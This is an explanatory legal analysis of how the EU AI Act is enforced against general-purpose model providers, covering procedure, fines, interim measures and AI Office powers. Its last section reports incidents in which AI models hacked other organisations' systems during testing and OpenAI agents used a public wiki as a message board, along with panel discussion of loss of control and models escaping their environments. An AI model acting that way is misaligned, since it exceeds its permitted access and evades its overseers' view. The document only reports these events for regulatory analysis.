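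Experts must commit to keeping what they learn confidential and to maintaining suitable security throughout their appointment. The Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. The regulation also makes experts subject to the EU treaties' rule on professional secrecy, which continues to apply after their work ends, and to the Act's duty to delete data once they no longer need it. The reference to the deletion duty partly meets CCIA Europe's request for strict deletion rules.

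### From opening a case to a fine

The European Commission can investigate for as long as it likes before it opens proceedings for a fine. Its regulation sets no standard of suspicion for opening proceedings and no deadline for finishing them. A case that ends in a fine would go through these steps.

1. **Opening.** The Commission initiates proceedings against a provider for conduct that Article 101 makes punishable. The provider has no right to see the evidence yet.

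2. **Preliminary findings.** The Commission sends the provider its written case. From this point, the provider can ask for access to the Commission's file.

3. **Reply.** The provider answers in writing within the time that the Commission sets, which must be at least 21 days.

4. **Decision or closure.** The Commission either adopts a fining decision or closes the case by decision. If a downstream provider's complaint led to the proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing it.

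CCIA Europe wanted to leave closure entirely to the Commission. The Future of Life Institute supported the complainant's right to comment, because small companies have little commercial leverage over the providers they depend on.

#### The reply

A provider's reply may have up to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length, so a provider can attach test results but not further argument. CCIA Europe had asked the Commission to waive the limit in complex cases, but the regulation contains no waiver.

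The deadline will probably trouble providers more. CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. A provider can request an extension before the deadline expires, and the Commission must consider whether the extra time would harm the case. This rule covers every deadline the Commission sets under the Act, including those in information requests.

Waiting until the last day to submit a document is risky for a provider, because the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The Commission treats a digital document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement. A damaged file or one with an invalid electronic signature counts as received only once the provider has corrected the problem.

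The regulation also gives the provider no right to argue its case in person, only to reply in writing, though the Commission could still invite it to a meeting. BSA asked for an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, both of which exist in EU competition cases. They would be useful in a dispute about whether a safety test was good enough, where each side's engineers could question the other's.

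#### Access to the file

The provider receives only the documents that the preliminary findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. The Commission shows the complete documents only to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has engaged and named in advance. They must not be employees of the provider, and they may not tell it what the documents contain. If one of them joins the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, the Commission must be informed promptly.

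If the case against the provider in the Ghent example reaches this stage, the file will contain the law firms' emails and the software company's description of its product. The provider's outside experts can read everything and may notice that a fault in the Ghent company's software caused some of the leaks. But they cannot ask the provider's engineers whether this is plausible, because that would reveal the documents. They have one week to request a version they can share, and the Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases, when the document is indispensable to the defence.

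The time for the reply may already be running during that week. If the provider received the findings on Monday 1 March 2027, a 21-day deadline would expire on 22 March. If the Commission took until 10 March to settle the terms of disclosure, the experts would have 12 days left to read the file, ask for further documents and help write the reply. The provider would have a good case for an extension.

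In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside advisers, if disclosing it would harm the company that supplied it more than it would help the defence. The right of access also excludes internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel, so a provider may be unable to find out how the panel's members disagreed about its model.

#### Business secrets and complainants

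The Commission can require anyone who supplies documents to mark the business secrets in them, justify each claim and provide a version without the secrets. If the supplier does not, the Commission may treat the documents as containing no secrets. When the Commission disagrees with a claim, it gives the supplier one week to object before it discloses the information. If the supplier objects, the Commission must adopt a reasoned decision and then wait another week before disclosure, which would give the supplier a little time to go to court.

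Uuk wanted the regulation to treat a complainant's identity as confidential too. A company that builds on a model could lose access or face higher prices if the provider learns that it complained. The final text has no such rule. A complainant can claim that its name is confidential, but the Commission decides. In a case like the one in Ghent, the facts would probably identify the company anyway.

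#### Reopening and publication

The Commission can reopen a closed case if the measures it requested turn out not to work. This and its other stated grounds are only examples, so it could reopen a case for other reasons. The Actuarial Association of Europe objected in particular to letting a change in systemic risk justify reopening, since events outside the provider's control can change that risk. CCIA Europe wanted reopening to require significant new evidence. The Commission dropped the words "at any time" from the draft but set no limit of its own, so a provider's main protection is the limitation period.

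The Future of Life Institute had also asked the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations and to let researchers and civil society groups submit evidence during a case, but the final text provides for neither.

### How long the Commission has to impose a fine

The Act's articles set no time limit for fines on model providers, although recital 169 refers to "appropriate limitation periods" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 169*). The Procedural Regulation sets a five-year limit, which starts on the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues or recurs, when it stops.

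Any step in the Commission's investigation of the conduct restarts the five years. The regulation mentions information requests, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings, but the list is not exhaustive. The total may not exceed ten years, apart from time during which the Commission's decision is before the EU courts:

**Latest date for a fine = the earlier of (last step + 5 years) and (end of the conduct + 10 years), plus time in court**

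Suppose a provider gives the AI Office a misleading answer on 5 October 2026 and the Commission begins to doubt it only years later. Leaving aside the day or so that the rules on counting time can add, the deadlines would move like this:

| Date | Event | Latest date for a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2026 | The provider gives the misleading answer | 5 October 2031 |
| 3 March 2031 | The Commission requests access to the model to check the answer | 3 March 2036 |
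| 1 June 2035 | The Commission opens proceedings | 5 October 2036 |

Without the outer limit, the last step would have given the Commission until June 2040. If the Commission fined the provider in July 2036 and the court case over the fine lasted two years, the limit would move to October 2038. If the court annulled the decision over a procedural error, the Commission would then have a few months to adopt a corrected one.

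CCIA Europe wanted each step to pause the limitation period instead of restarting it, and wanted an exhaustive list of steps. The Commission can easily gain another five years, because inviting a provider to a structured dialogue takes almost no effort. However, the Commission already uses similar rules in competition cases and under the Digital Services Act, as Uuk notes, and complicated investigations do take years. Still, ten years is a very long time for AI models, and few of those on sale in 2026 will still be in use when the limit expires. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a similar ten-year cap for cases about AI systems, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

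Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. Each attempt to enforce payment restarts the five years, and there is no limit on the total time.

### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures even before it has opened proceedings. These can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also show a prima facie infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one.

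Suppose a provider publishes the weights of a new model, and two days later security researchers show that it can break into hospital networks with little help. The provider has no record of adversarial testing. Under Article 93, the Commission could order safeguards only after a full evaluation, and a million people might have downloaded the model by then. With interim measures, it could order the provider to take down the files within days.

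The Commission can impose interim measures only when there is an apparent infringement. It could not use this power against a provider that had tested its model properly and met all its other duties, however dangerous the model turned out to be. Safeguards under Article 93 do not require an apparent infringement.

The wording also seems to cover models that have not yet reached the market. But most duties begin only when a provider places its model on the market, so the Commission could allege few infringements before release. One might be a failure to notify the AI Office of a model with systemic risk. Uuk asked the Commission to confirm that the power also covers models already on the market. It probably does, because "making available" in the Act includes every supply of a model, not just the first.

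#### What the provision leaves out

The Commission can order interim measures only "before opening proceedings". Once it opens a case, it apparently loses this power, even if the danger appears at that stage. Uuk calls this limit arbitrary. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the Commission can order such measures in the context of proceedings. The Commission could delay opening a case to keep the power, which would do little to help the provider.

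Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration and does not oblige the Commission to open proceedings afterwards, so in theory a provisional ban could last indefinitely. A court would probably not accept this, because interim measures are by definition temporary.

CCIA Europe also criticised the lack of a right to be heard. Providers' procedural rights under Article 94 of the Act probably fill this gap. In an urgent case, the Commission could act first, but would then have to hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

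#### Did the Act authorise them?

It is an open legal question whether the Act allows the regulation to give the Commission the power to stop the supply of a model before proceedings open. The Commission based the regulation on Article 92(6), which requires it to set out arrangements and conditions for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which requires it to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Stopping the supply of a model is not part of evaluating it. The Commission can use the power only before proceedings open, so it is hard to describe the power as an arrangement for those proceedings, and it is not a safeguard for the provider. The regulation's recitals do not explain the power.

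CCIA Europe argued on this basis that the Commission should delete the provision, since the legislators had granted interim powers only for AI systems. The Court of Justice's case law gives the argument some support. In *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13), a 2014 case about a European network of job centres, the Court held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it.

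The best argument for the Commission comes from competition law. In *Camera Care* (792/79 R, 1980), the Court found that the Commission could order interim measures even though the legislation did not mention them. The Commission had the power to end infringements, which would have been of little use if the damage was done before it decided. Article 93 similarly lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model. If that power includes acting provisionally, Article 5(3) only describes how the Commission will use a power it already has.

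The 1984 judgment in *Ford* (228/82 and 229/82) weakens the comparison. The Court annulled an interim measure because it went beyond what the Commission could have ordered in its final decision. A decision under Article 101 can only impose a fine. The Commission would therefore have to link its interim measures to Article 93, although the regulation links them to fining proceedings and does not cite Article 93 as a legal basis.

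Much then depends on how the Court reads Article 93. If the Commission may request a withdrawal whenever this is "necessary and appropriate", it hardly needed Article 5(3). If the Commission must first establish an infringement or a serious systemic risk, Article 5(3) looks like a new power, because it lets the Commission act on weaker evidence than the Act requires. The Future of Life Institute argues persuasively, as a matter of policy, that interim measures are indispensable, but the legislators could have added them when they amended the Act in July 2026.

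The uncertainty also affects enforcement, because Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring "a measure requested under Article 93" but does not mention interim measures. A provider that kept supplying its model despite an interim order could argue that no provision penalises this. The Commission could still fine it for the original infringement, if it proved one. In an emergency, the Commission would be safer basing its order on Article 93 as well, because the order might then remain valid even if the Court struck down Article 5(3).

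### Periodic penalty payments

The regulation refers several times to "periodic penalty payments", which Article 101 of the Act mentions without empowering the Commission to impose them. The regulation sets a time limit for imposing them but does not specify when the Commission may do so or how high they can be. In April 2026, Uuk pointed out this gap and asked the Commission to fill it, as the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act do expressly. The Commission did not change the wording.

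It is therefore unsettled whether the Commission can impose such payments on model providers, but the arguments against it are stronger. Setting a time limit for a penalty does not create the penalty, and the Commission could not easily have created it in an implementing act, because Article 101 lets it regulate the procedure for fines and does not mention new sanctions. The rules on limitation periods closely resemble those in the Digital Services Act, which does provide for these payments, so the drafters may simply have copied the phrase from there.

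Periodic payments would be most useful against a provider that refuses to open its model to testers. A single fine may not persuade a rich company to cooperate if it expects the test to go badly. If the provider still refused, the Commission could make a new request and impose a second fine, but before each fine it would have to send preliminary findings and wait at least 21 days for a reply.

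## July 2026: separate powers over AI systems built on a provider's own model

In July 2026 the legislators created daily penalties for AI systems, but not for models. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, gave the AI Office a second set of powers, which covers products such as chatbots and search features. Google and OpenAI therefore have to meet two sets of rules that the Office enforces: the duties in Chapter V, as providers of models, and the Act's rules for AI systems, as providers of Gemini and ChatGPT. The Office enforces the rules for AI systems under Articles 75 to 75d.

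The Office's powers over AI systems built on a provider's own model are stronger in several respects than its powers over the models themselves. For example, it can search a company's premises when investigating a faulty chatbot, but not when investigating the model the chatbot runs on.

### Which systems the AI Office supervises

The 2024 Act already let the AI Office supervise systems whose provider had also made the model. Under the amended Article 75(1), in the European Union's Digital Omnibus, it has exclusive competence over two groups of systems:

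- systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same provider developed both or if the two providers belong to the same undertaking;
- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated.

The words "same undertaking" prevent a company from avoiding the AI Office by putting its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another. For the second group, it does not matter who made the model. A start-up whose assistant runs inside a designated social network answers to the AI Office even if it licensed the model from someone else. The Belgian authorities still supervise the software company in Ghent, because it built its email assistant on another company's model and sells the assistant directly to law firms.

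The first group has four exceptions, where national authorities remain responsible:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts;
- high-risk systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
- systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions, to the extent that Article 74(6) covers them;
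- high-risk systems for the administration of justice.

A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to score loan applicants would therefore normally answer to its financial supervisor. The last exception does not extend to systems meant to influence elections, which fall under the same point of Annex III but remain under the AI Office.

Companies and public bodies that only use a system remain under national supervision unless they belong to the provider's group. If a hospital uses ChatGPT unlawfully, the national authority deals with the hospital and the AI Office deals with OpenAI.

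#### The argument for moving supervision to Brussels

In December 2025, the Commission defended the transfer in *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation to officials from the member states. It estimated that the new task would require the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from elsewhere in the Commission, and that the member states would need 117 between them to do the same work. These are the Commission's figures for its own proposal, but some saving is plausible because the AI Office already has to understand the underlying models.

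Some governments evidently doubted that the Office would be independent enough. The Commission replied that the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, so the Act's independence requirements for such authorities do not apply to it. This reply is legally coherent but does little to address doubts about the Office's independence.

The Commission had planned to specify these powers in an implementing act, but the legislators wrote them into the Act itself, as Articles 75a to 75d. The powers are therefore less open to the objection that industry groups raised against interim measures for models.

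#### What national authorities can still do

A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the AI Office to act. If the authority sends "well-founded and sufficient reasons" through its country's single point of contact, the Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers, and give reasons if it will not. Before the Office bans or withdraws a system from a national market, it must notify that country's authority, which has no veto.

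### The rules that apply so far

For now, the AI Office can use these powers mainly to enforce the bans in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. Mätzler notes that the Commission announced the start of both together with its powers over models. Two further bans took effect on 2 December 2026, one on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The duties for high-risk systems follow in December 2027 and August 2028.

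The high-risk rules require an outside assessment of some systems before they reach the market. The AI Office will also be responsible for this assessment for the systems it supervises, but the Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies. The provider pays for the assessment.

### Article 75a: investigating a system

The AI Office can use its investigative powers on its own initiative or after a complaint under Article 85, which anyone can make. It can request information, inspect premises and order access to a system before it opens a formal investigation. To open one, it needs reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement and must notify the company.

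A company may ignore a simple request for information but not a binding decision, and any answer it gives must be correct. Oddly, a company risks a smaller fine for giving false information (1% of its turnover) than for defying a binding decision (3%).

The Office can also order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. It can do this without first requesting documents or consulting the AI Board, both of which it must usually do before testing a model. If it finds an infringement, it can charge the company for the full cost of its work, including staff time.

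#### Inspections

During an inspection, officials may enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, question staff and seal rooms or files. They must tell the company what the investigation is about, and must inform the national authority beforehand. If the company obstructs them, the member state must help them, with police if necessary.

Some countries require a court warrant for an inspection. The national judge can then check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, and can ask why the AI Office suspects an infringement. The judge cannot demand the case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision.

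The main weakness of these powers is that EU officials cannot enter offices in the United States, where OpenAI and Google do much of their engineering. But officials may examine records "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored", and Article 75a also allows remote inspections. The Office could argue that these provisions cover files on an American server that employees in Dublin can open, though a company would probably contest that.

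#### Evidence about the model

An inspection concerning a chatbot may uncover evidence about the model behind it, such as a failed safety test that the company never reported. Article 75a allows the AI Office to use what it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation". The Regulation also covers the duties of model providers, so the clause does not by itself stop the Office from using that evidence in a case about the model.

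EU competition law suggests a limit on using one investigation to look for evidence for another. In *Dow Benelux* (85/87, 1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may use documents from an inspection only for the inspection's stated purpose, but may open a new inquiry into something it came across by chance. In *Deutsche Bahn* (C-583/13 P, 2015), the Court annulled later inspections because the Commission had briefed its inspectors on a separate suspicion before the first inspection. If the Court applied these rulings here, the AI Office could follow up the failed test with an information request under Article 91, but it could not use a search concerning a chatbot to look for evidence about the model.

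### Articles 75b to 75d: from commitments to penalties

Once the AI Office has opened an investigation, the company can offer commitments to comply with any relevant duty, and the Office can make them binding and end the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied incorrect information, or if the facts change materially.

Otherwise, the Office sends preliminary findings, which must explain the measures it is considering. If it then finds an infringement, it adopts a non-compliance decision, and it can fine the company and order it to correct the problem within a reasonable period.

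#### Fines

Article 75c takes its maximum fines from Article 99:

| Conduct | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million |
| Other infringements, defying a decision, breaking a binding commitment | 3% or €15 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 1% or €7.5 million |

The Omnibus extended the lower cap on fines for small and medium-sized companies to small mid-caps, which are companies that have recently outgrown that category. The extension does not apply to fines for prohibited practices.

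#### Periodic penalty payments

The AI Office can also impose a penalty for each day that a company refuses to submit to an investigation or inspection, answer a binding request, keep its commitments or carry out corrective measures. The daily cap is 5% of the company's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" in the previous financial year.

The wording is clumsy. Read literally, it might allow 5% of *annual* turnover every day, so that a company would owe more than a year's turnover within three weeks. The Digital Services Act has almost the same clause, and the sensible reading is 5% of average daily turnover. With *T* as annual turnover:

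**Maximum daily penalty = 0.05 × *T* ÷ 365**

For a group with an annual turnover of €300 billion, this comes to about €41 million a day. For a group of any size, 219 days at the maximum rate would add up to 3% of annual turnover, and Article 75c sets no limit on the total. A company might accept a single fine to keep inspectors away from its records, but a long refusal would be much more expensive.

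#### Rights of defence and publication

Companies can see the AI Office's file under terms that protect business secrets, which the Office sets if the parties can't agree. The Court of Justice can review fines and daily penalties as fully as it can fines on model providers. The Office must publish its decisions on commitments, infringements and penalties, and name the company. The rules for models contain no such duty, so the public may learn more about how the Office treats chatbots than how it treats models.

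### The draft procedural rules of October 2026

On 12 October 2026 the Commission published a draft implementing regulation for these cases. Rijo reports that its nine articles cover access to the file, business secrets and limitation periods. As in cases about models, only a company's outside advisers would see the unredacted file. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years.

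The consultation closed on 9 November. The Commission planned to adopt the regulation in the fourth quarter but had apparently not done so by early December. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, dated 19 November, broadly supports the text but asks for equal treatment on time limits and more protection for third parties that supply information.

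The AI Office can investigate without waiting for these rules. Articles 75a to 75d already set out its powers and the basic rights of defence, and a company needs detailed rules on file access only once it has to respond to allegations.

### The two sets of powers compared

Two of the differences below come from general market surveillance law. Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers that national authorities have under the Act and the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. These powers include provisional bans under Article 79 and, if nothing else can remove a serious risk, orders that can lead internet providers to block a website.

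| Power | Models | AI systems under Article 75(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | None | Remote, or at business premises in the EU |
| Testing | After consulting the AI Board; also requires an earlier information request, unless the aim is to investigate systemic risk | By order for access, with neither condition |
| Interim measures | Before proceedings open, if urgent and based on an apparent infringement; legal basis disputed | Provisional ban if the company does not correct a risky system in time |
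| Binding commitments | Only to reduce systemic risks | On any relevant duty |
| Recall | Possible, but the Act does not define it for models | Possible and defined; blocking of websites as a last resort |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices, otherwise 3% or €15 million; 1% or €7.5 million for false information |
| Daily penalties | Mentioned, but probably not available | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

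### One fault, two routes

Suppose a group with a turnover of €20 billion offers a shopping chatbot that runs on its own model, which has systemic risk. The chatbot learns to frighten elderly users about their savings, and many of them lose large sums on investments it recommends. The AI Office does not yet know whether the fault lies in the model or in the product team's instructions.

Under the system rules, the group is suspected of breaching the Article 5 ban on exploiting people's age-related vulnerabilities in a way that causes significant harm. The Office can order the group to keep the chatbot's records, can search its Dublin office for evidence of the product team's experiments, and can demand a correction. The maximum fine is €1.4 billion, and the maximum daily penalty is about €2.7 million.

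Under the model rules, the Office examines whether the provider properly assessed and reduced the risk of large-scale manipulation, as Article 55 requires. It can ask for the test results, evaluate the model, and request safeguards if the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk. The maximum fine is €600 million if the whole group's turnover counts.

The Office would probably start with the system, because that would let it secure evidence and stop the harm faster. But correcting the chatbot would not help other companies that built products on the same model. If the fault were in the model, the Office would need its powers over models to protect those companies' customers.

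### Punishing the same conduct twice

Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence, a principle known as *ne bis in idem*. The Court of Justice applies it to administrative fines severe enough to count as criminal.

Recital 32 of the Omnibus refers to the principle, but in connection with the Digital Services Act. A chatbot inside a large platform can infringe both that Act and the AI Act, so the authorities must coordinate and take earlier final fines for the same conduct into account. They may use information obtained under one law for the other only if the company agrees. The Omnibus contains no similar passage for a model and a system that both fall under the AI Act, so a company would have to rely mainly on the Charter.

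The Court looks at the facts rather than the legal label. *bpost* (C-117/20, 2022) concerned a Belgian postal company that faced proceedings from both a postal regulator and a competition authority. The Court accepted that two proceedings over the same facts can be lawful if they pursue different aims, are coordinated and lead to a proportionate total penalty. In *Nordzucker* (C-151/20), decided the same day, it held that two competition authorities could not both punish a company for the same facts when both were enforcing the ban on cartels.

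In the example, the two fines would probably concern different conduct if one was for skipping manipulation tests before the model's release and the other was for running a chatbot that exploited elderly users. If both fines were for releasing the same manipulative product, the group could cite *Nordzucker*, because one authority would be punishing it twice under one law. The Commission would reply that the two sets of rules have different aims, since one addresses risks that spread through many products and the other addresses harm from a particular product.

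The double jeopardy principle protects a company only once the first decision is final, so the AI Office can investigate under both sets of powers at the same time. The principle also applies only to the same offender, so a corporate group could have less protection if one subsidiary provides the model and another provides the chatbot. An order to correct the chatbot is not a punishment, so the Office could still issue one after fining the group over the model.

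## August to December 2026: the first information requests

When the Commission gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026, it was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. By early December, it had not publicly used any stronger power.

### The July incidents and the first talks

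Both incidents happened while the companies were testing models. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Neither company had planned the attacks, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the hacks before disclosing them publicly, and would report more. In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo quotes one official as saying that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". The Commission could not do so until 2 August, when its enforcement powers took effect.

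These early briefings may matter in a later case, because Article 55 had required providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents since August 2025. If the briefings were prompt and complete, the Commission would have little to criticise about the reporting, and any case would have to concern how the companies assessed and contained the risk beforehand.

The AI Office could also learn of incidents through its new complaint and whistleblower channels. The whistleblower tool is probably the most useful for incidents inside a laboratory, since employees often know about a failure long before outsiders do. A company whose systems a model has attacked has a formal right to complain under Article 89 only if it also builds products on that model, though it can still write to the Office without that right. No official has publicly linked any of the requests to a complaint or a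 tip.

### The requests of 24 August

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced the first requests in an interview on 26 August, two days after the AI Office sent them. She described two strands in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The first strand concerned security and safety. The Commission asked how developers protect their models and the physical infrastructure around them. Virkkunen said the main aim was to prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release. These questions correspond fairly closely to the duties in Article 55.

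The second strand concerned copyright and training data, and the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission approached developers that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers' summaries were missing or lacked detail.

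The copyright questions may produce the first clear infringements, because anyone can see whether a provider has published a summary of its training content. The Commission would not have to test a model or argue about the state of the art. But a provider whose models all reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until August 2027 to publish one, and could answer that part of the request by giving its models' release dates.

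#### How many companies received which questions

Reports differ on what the figure of 30 covers. Euractiv links it only to copyright. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) applies it to the requests as a whole and says the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

Mätzler's account suggests how both could be right. He founded a firm that represents model providers in the EU, so he is likely to know more about the letters than most commentators. He reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies probably received questions about the general duties, and a smaller group also had to answer questions about security. No report gives the size of that group.

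Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply to Euractiv. She also said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months.

A provider that had cooperated informally could therefore avoid a formal letter, at least at first, and so avoid the clear risk of a fine for giving a misleading answer.

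### What a "simple request for information" may be

The letters of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Several EU laws use this as a technical term for a request that a company may decline.

The template for these requests comes from competition law. Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can ask for information by simple request or by binding decision. A company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. A company that receives a decision must answer in full and on time, and it can challenge the decision in court. The Digital Services Act and the AI Act's rules for AI systems both follow this pattern.

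| Rules | Must the company answer a simple request? | Maximum fine for a misleading answer | Maximum fine for not answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law | No | 1% of turnover | 1%, but only after a binding decision |
| Digital Services Act | No | 1% of turnover | 1%, but only after a binding decision |
| AI Act, AI systems | No | 1% or €7.5 million | 3% or €15 million, but only after a binding decision |
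| AI Act, models | Article 91 has only one kind of request, which the provider must answer | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million, with no separate decision required |

The Commission can fine a company that ignored the August letter if the letter was a request under Article 91, because every request under that Article is compulsory. This is true whatever the letter's title. Its content matters more, specifically whether it cited Article 91 as its legal basis and warned of fines, as the Article requires.

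In practice, the Commission may work in two steps, as it does under the other laws. Euractiv explains that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a new request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. The AI Office may have borrowed both the title and the procedure from the Digital Services Act, which the same part of the Commission enforces.

A fine for ignoring only the first letter would be hard to defend, because the Commission must show intent or negligence and the company could reply that a "simple request" is voluntary everywhere else in EU law. If the Commission normally sends a second request before a fine, as Euractiv describes, that would support the company's argument. This defence would fail after a second letter that clearly demanded an answer.

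Answering carelessly is riskier than the title suggests. Article 101 penalises incomplete answers however the Commission asked for the information, whereas competition law does so only if it asked by decision. If the title did make the first letter voluntary, a provider that answered half the questions could be worse off than one that did not reply.

The Commission pursues companies that fail to answer information requests under other laws. Sorainen (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that the online marketplace Temu failed to comply with several requests under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, potentially obstructing an investigation. The Commission had also carried out an unannounced inspection in Ireland in that case. It cannot inspect a model provider's premises in a case about a model, so it has even more reason to insist on answers.

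### September: an incident report, tests by ENISA and a warning about recall

#### OpenAI's report on the Graz wiki

On 5 September, OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used the DseWiki, a website in Graz, Austria, as a message board. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed two days later that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. The Commission is not known to have acknowledged any other incident report on a case after the July disclosures.

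Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the case for weeks before 5 September. If so, and if OpenAI also waited weeks to tell the AI Office, part of the delay probably fell after 2 August, when the Commission could impose fines.

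The Commission would still have to show that the incident was serious. Under the Act, a serious incident must involve harm such as death, serious damage to health or property, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Agents leaving messages on a wiki may not have caused any of these. OpenAI might have reported the case out of caution, and a company should not be worse off for reporting more than it has to.

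Regnier also said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that providers had to be precise about the measures they planned. His remarks suggest that the AI Office wanted more detail from providers, though he did not say that OpenAI's report was inadequate.

#### The tests by ENISA

Cornelißen reports that by 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model while talks with Anthropic over Mythos continued. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier as saying that once the AI Office's powers began, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos.

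It was initially unclear who would do the testing. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Regnier named three candidates: ENISA, the AI Office and the Office's parent department in the Commission. In June, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory in August "where necessary", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. By then, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos.

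ENISA's access was probably still voluntary, and the companies could presumably end it without being fined under Article 101. ENISA's work does not appear to be an evaluation under Article 92. ENISA is an agency separate from the Commission, and the Commission has not announced that it consulted the AI Board or issued a decision demanding access.

This limits what the Commission can do with the results. If ENISA found that one of the models was dangerously good at hacking, the Commission would still have to do its own evaluation before it could order the provider to reduce the risk.

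#### The remark about recall

At the Commission's daily briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked Regnier about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He answered that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the AI Act was "fully enforced". He said the Commission could evaluate models, demand that providers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

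Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. Regnier was describing a power in the Act and did not say the Commission planned to use it. The Commission had not yet evaluated either company's model, so an order to withdraw one would have been hard to justify as proportionate. It also declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, although a withdrawal order would have to specify them.

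The pressure on OpenAI also increased that day because researchers published an account of an attack by its agents in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If OpenAI had known about a serious incident in May and not reported it, the AI Office would have reason to question the company about May as well as July.

Regnier also confirmed that the August requests had two strands. He said the requests had gone mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not say whether either company had received a formal request.

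### October: OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients

On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel. The Commission's *AI scientific panel* page lists three subjects: incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The panel could have sent the AI Office a qualified alert on any of these if it suspected a concrete risk from a particular model, but neither the panel nor the Commission has announced one.

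Virkkunen opened the meeting with a speech (SPEECH/26/2148). *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports her saying that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In August, Virkkunen had emphasised model theft, so either the questions had changed or she was now emphasising a different part of them.

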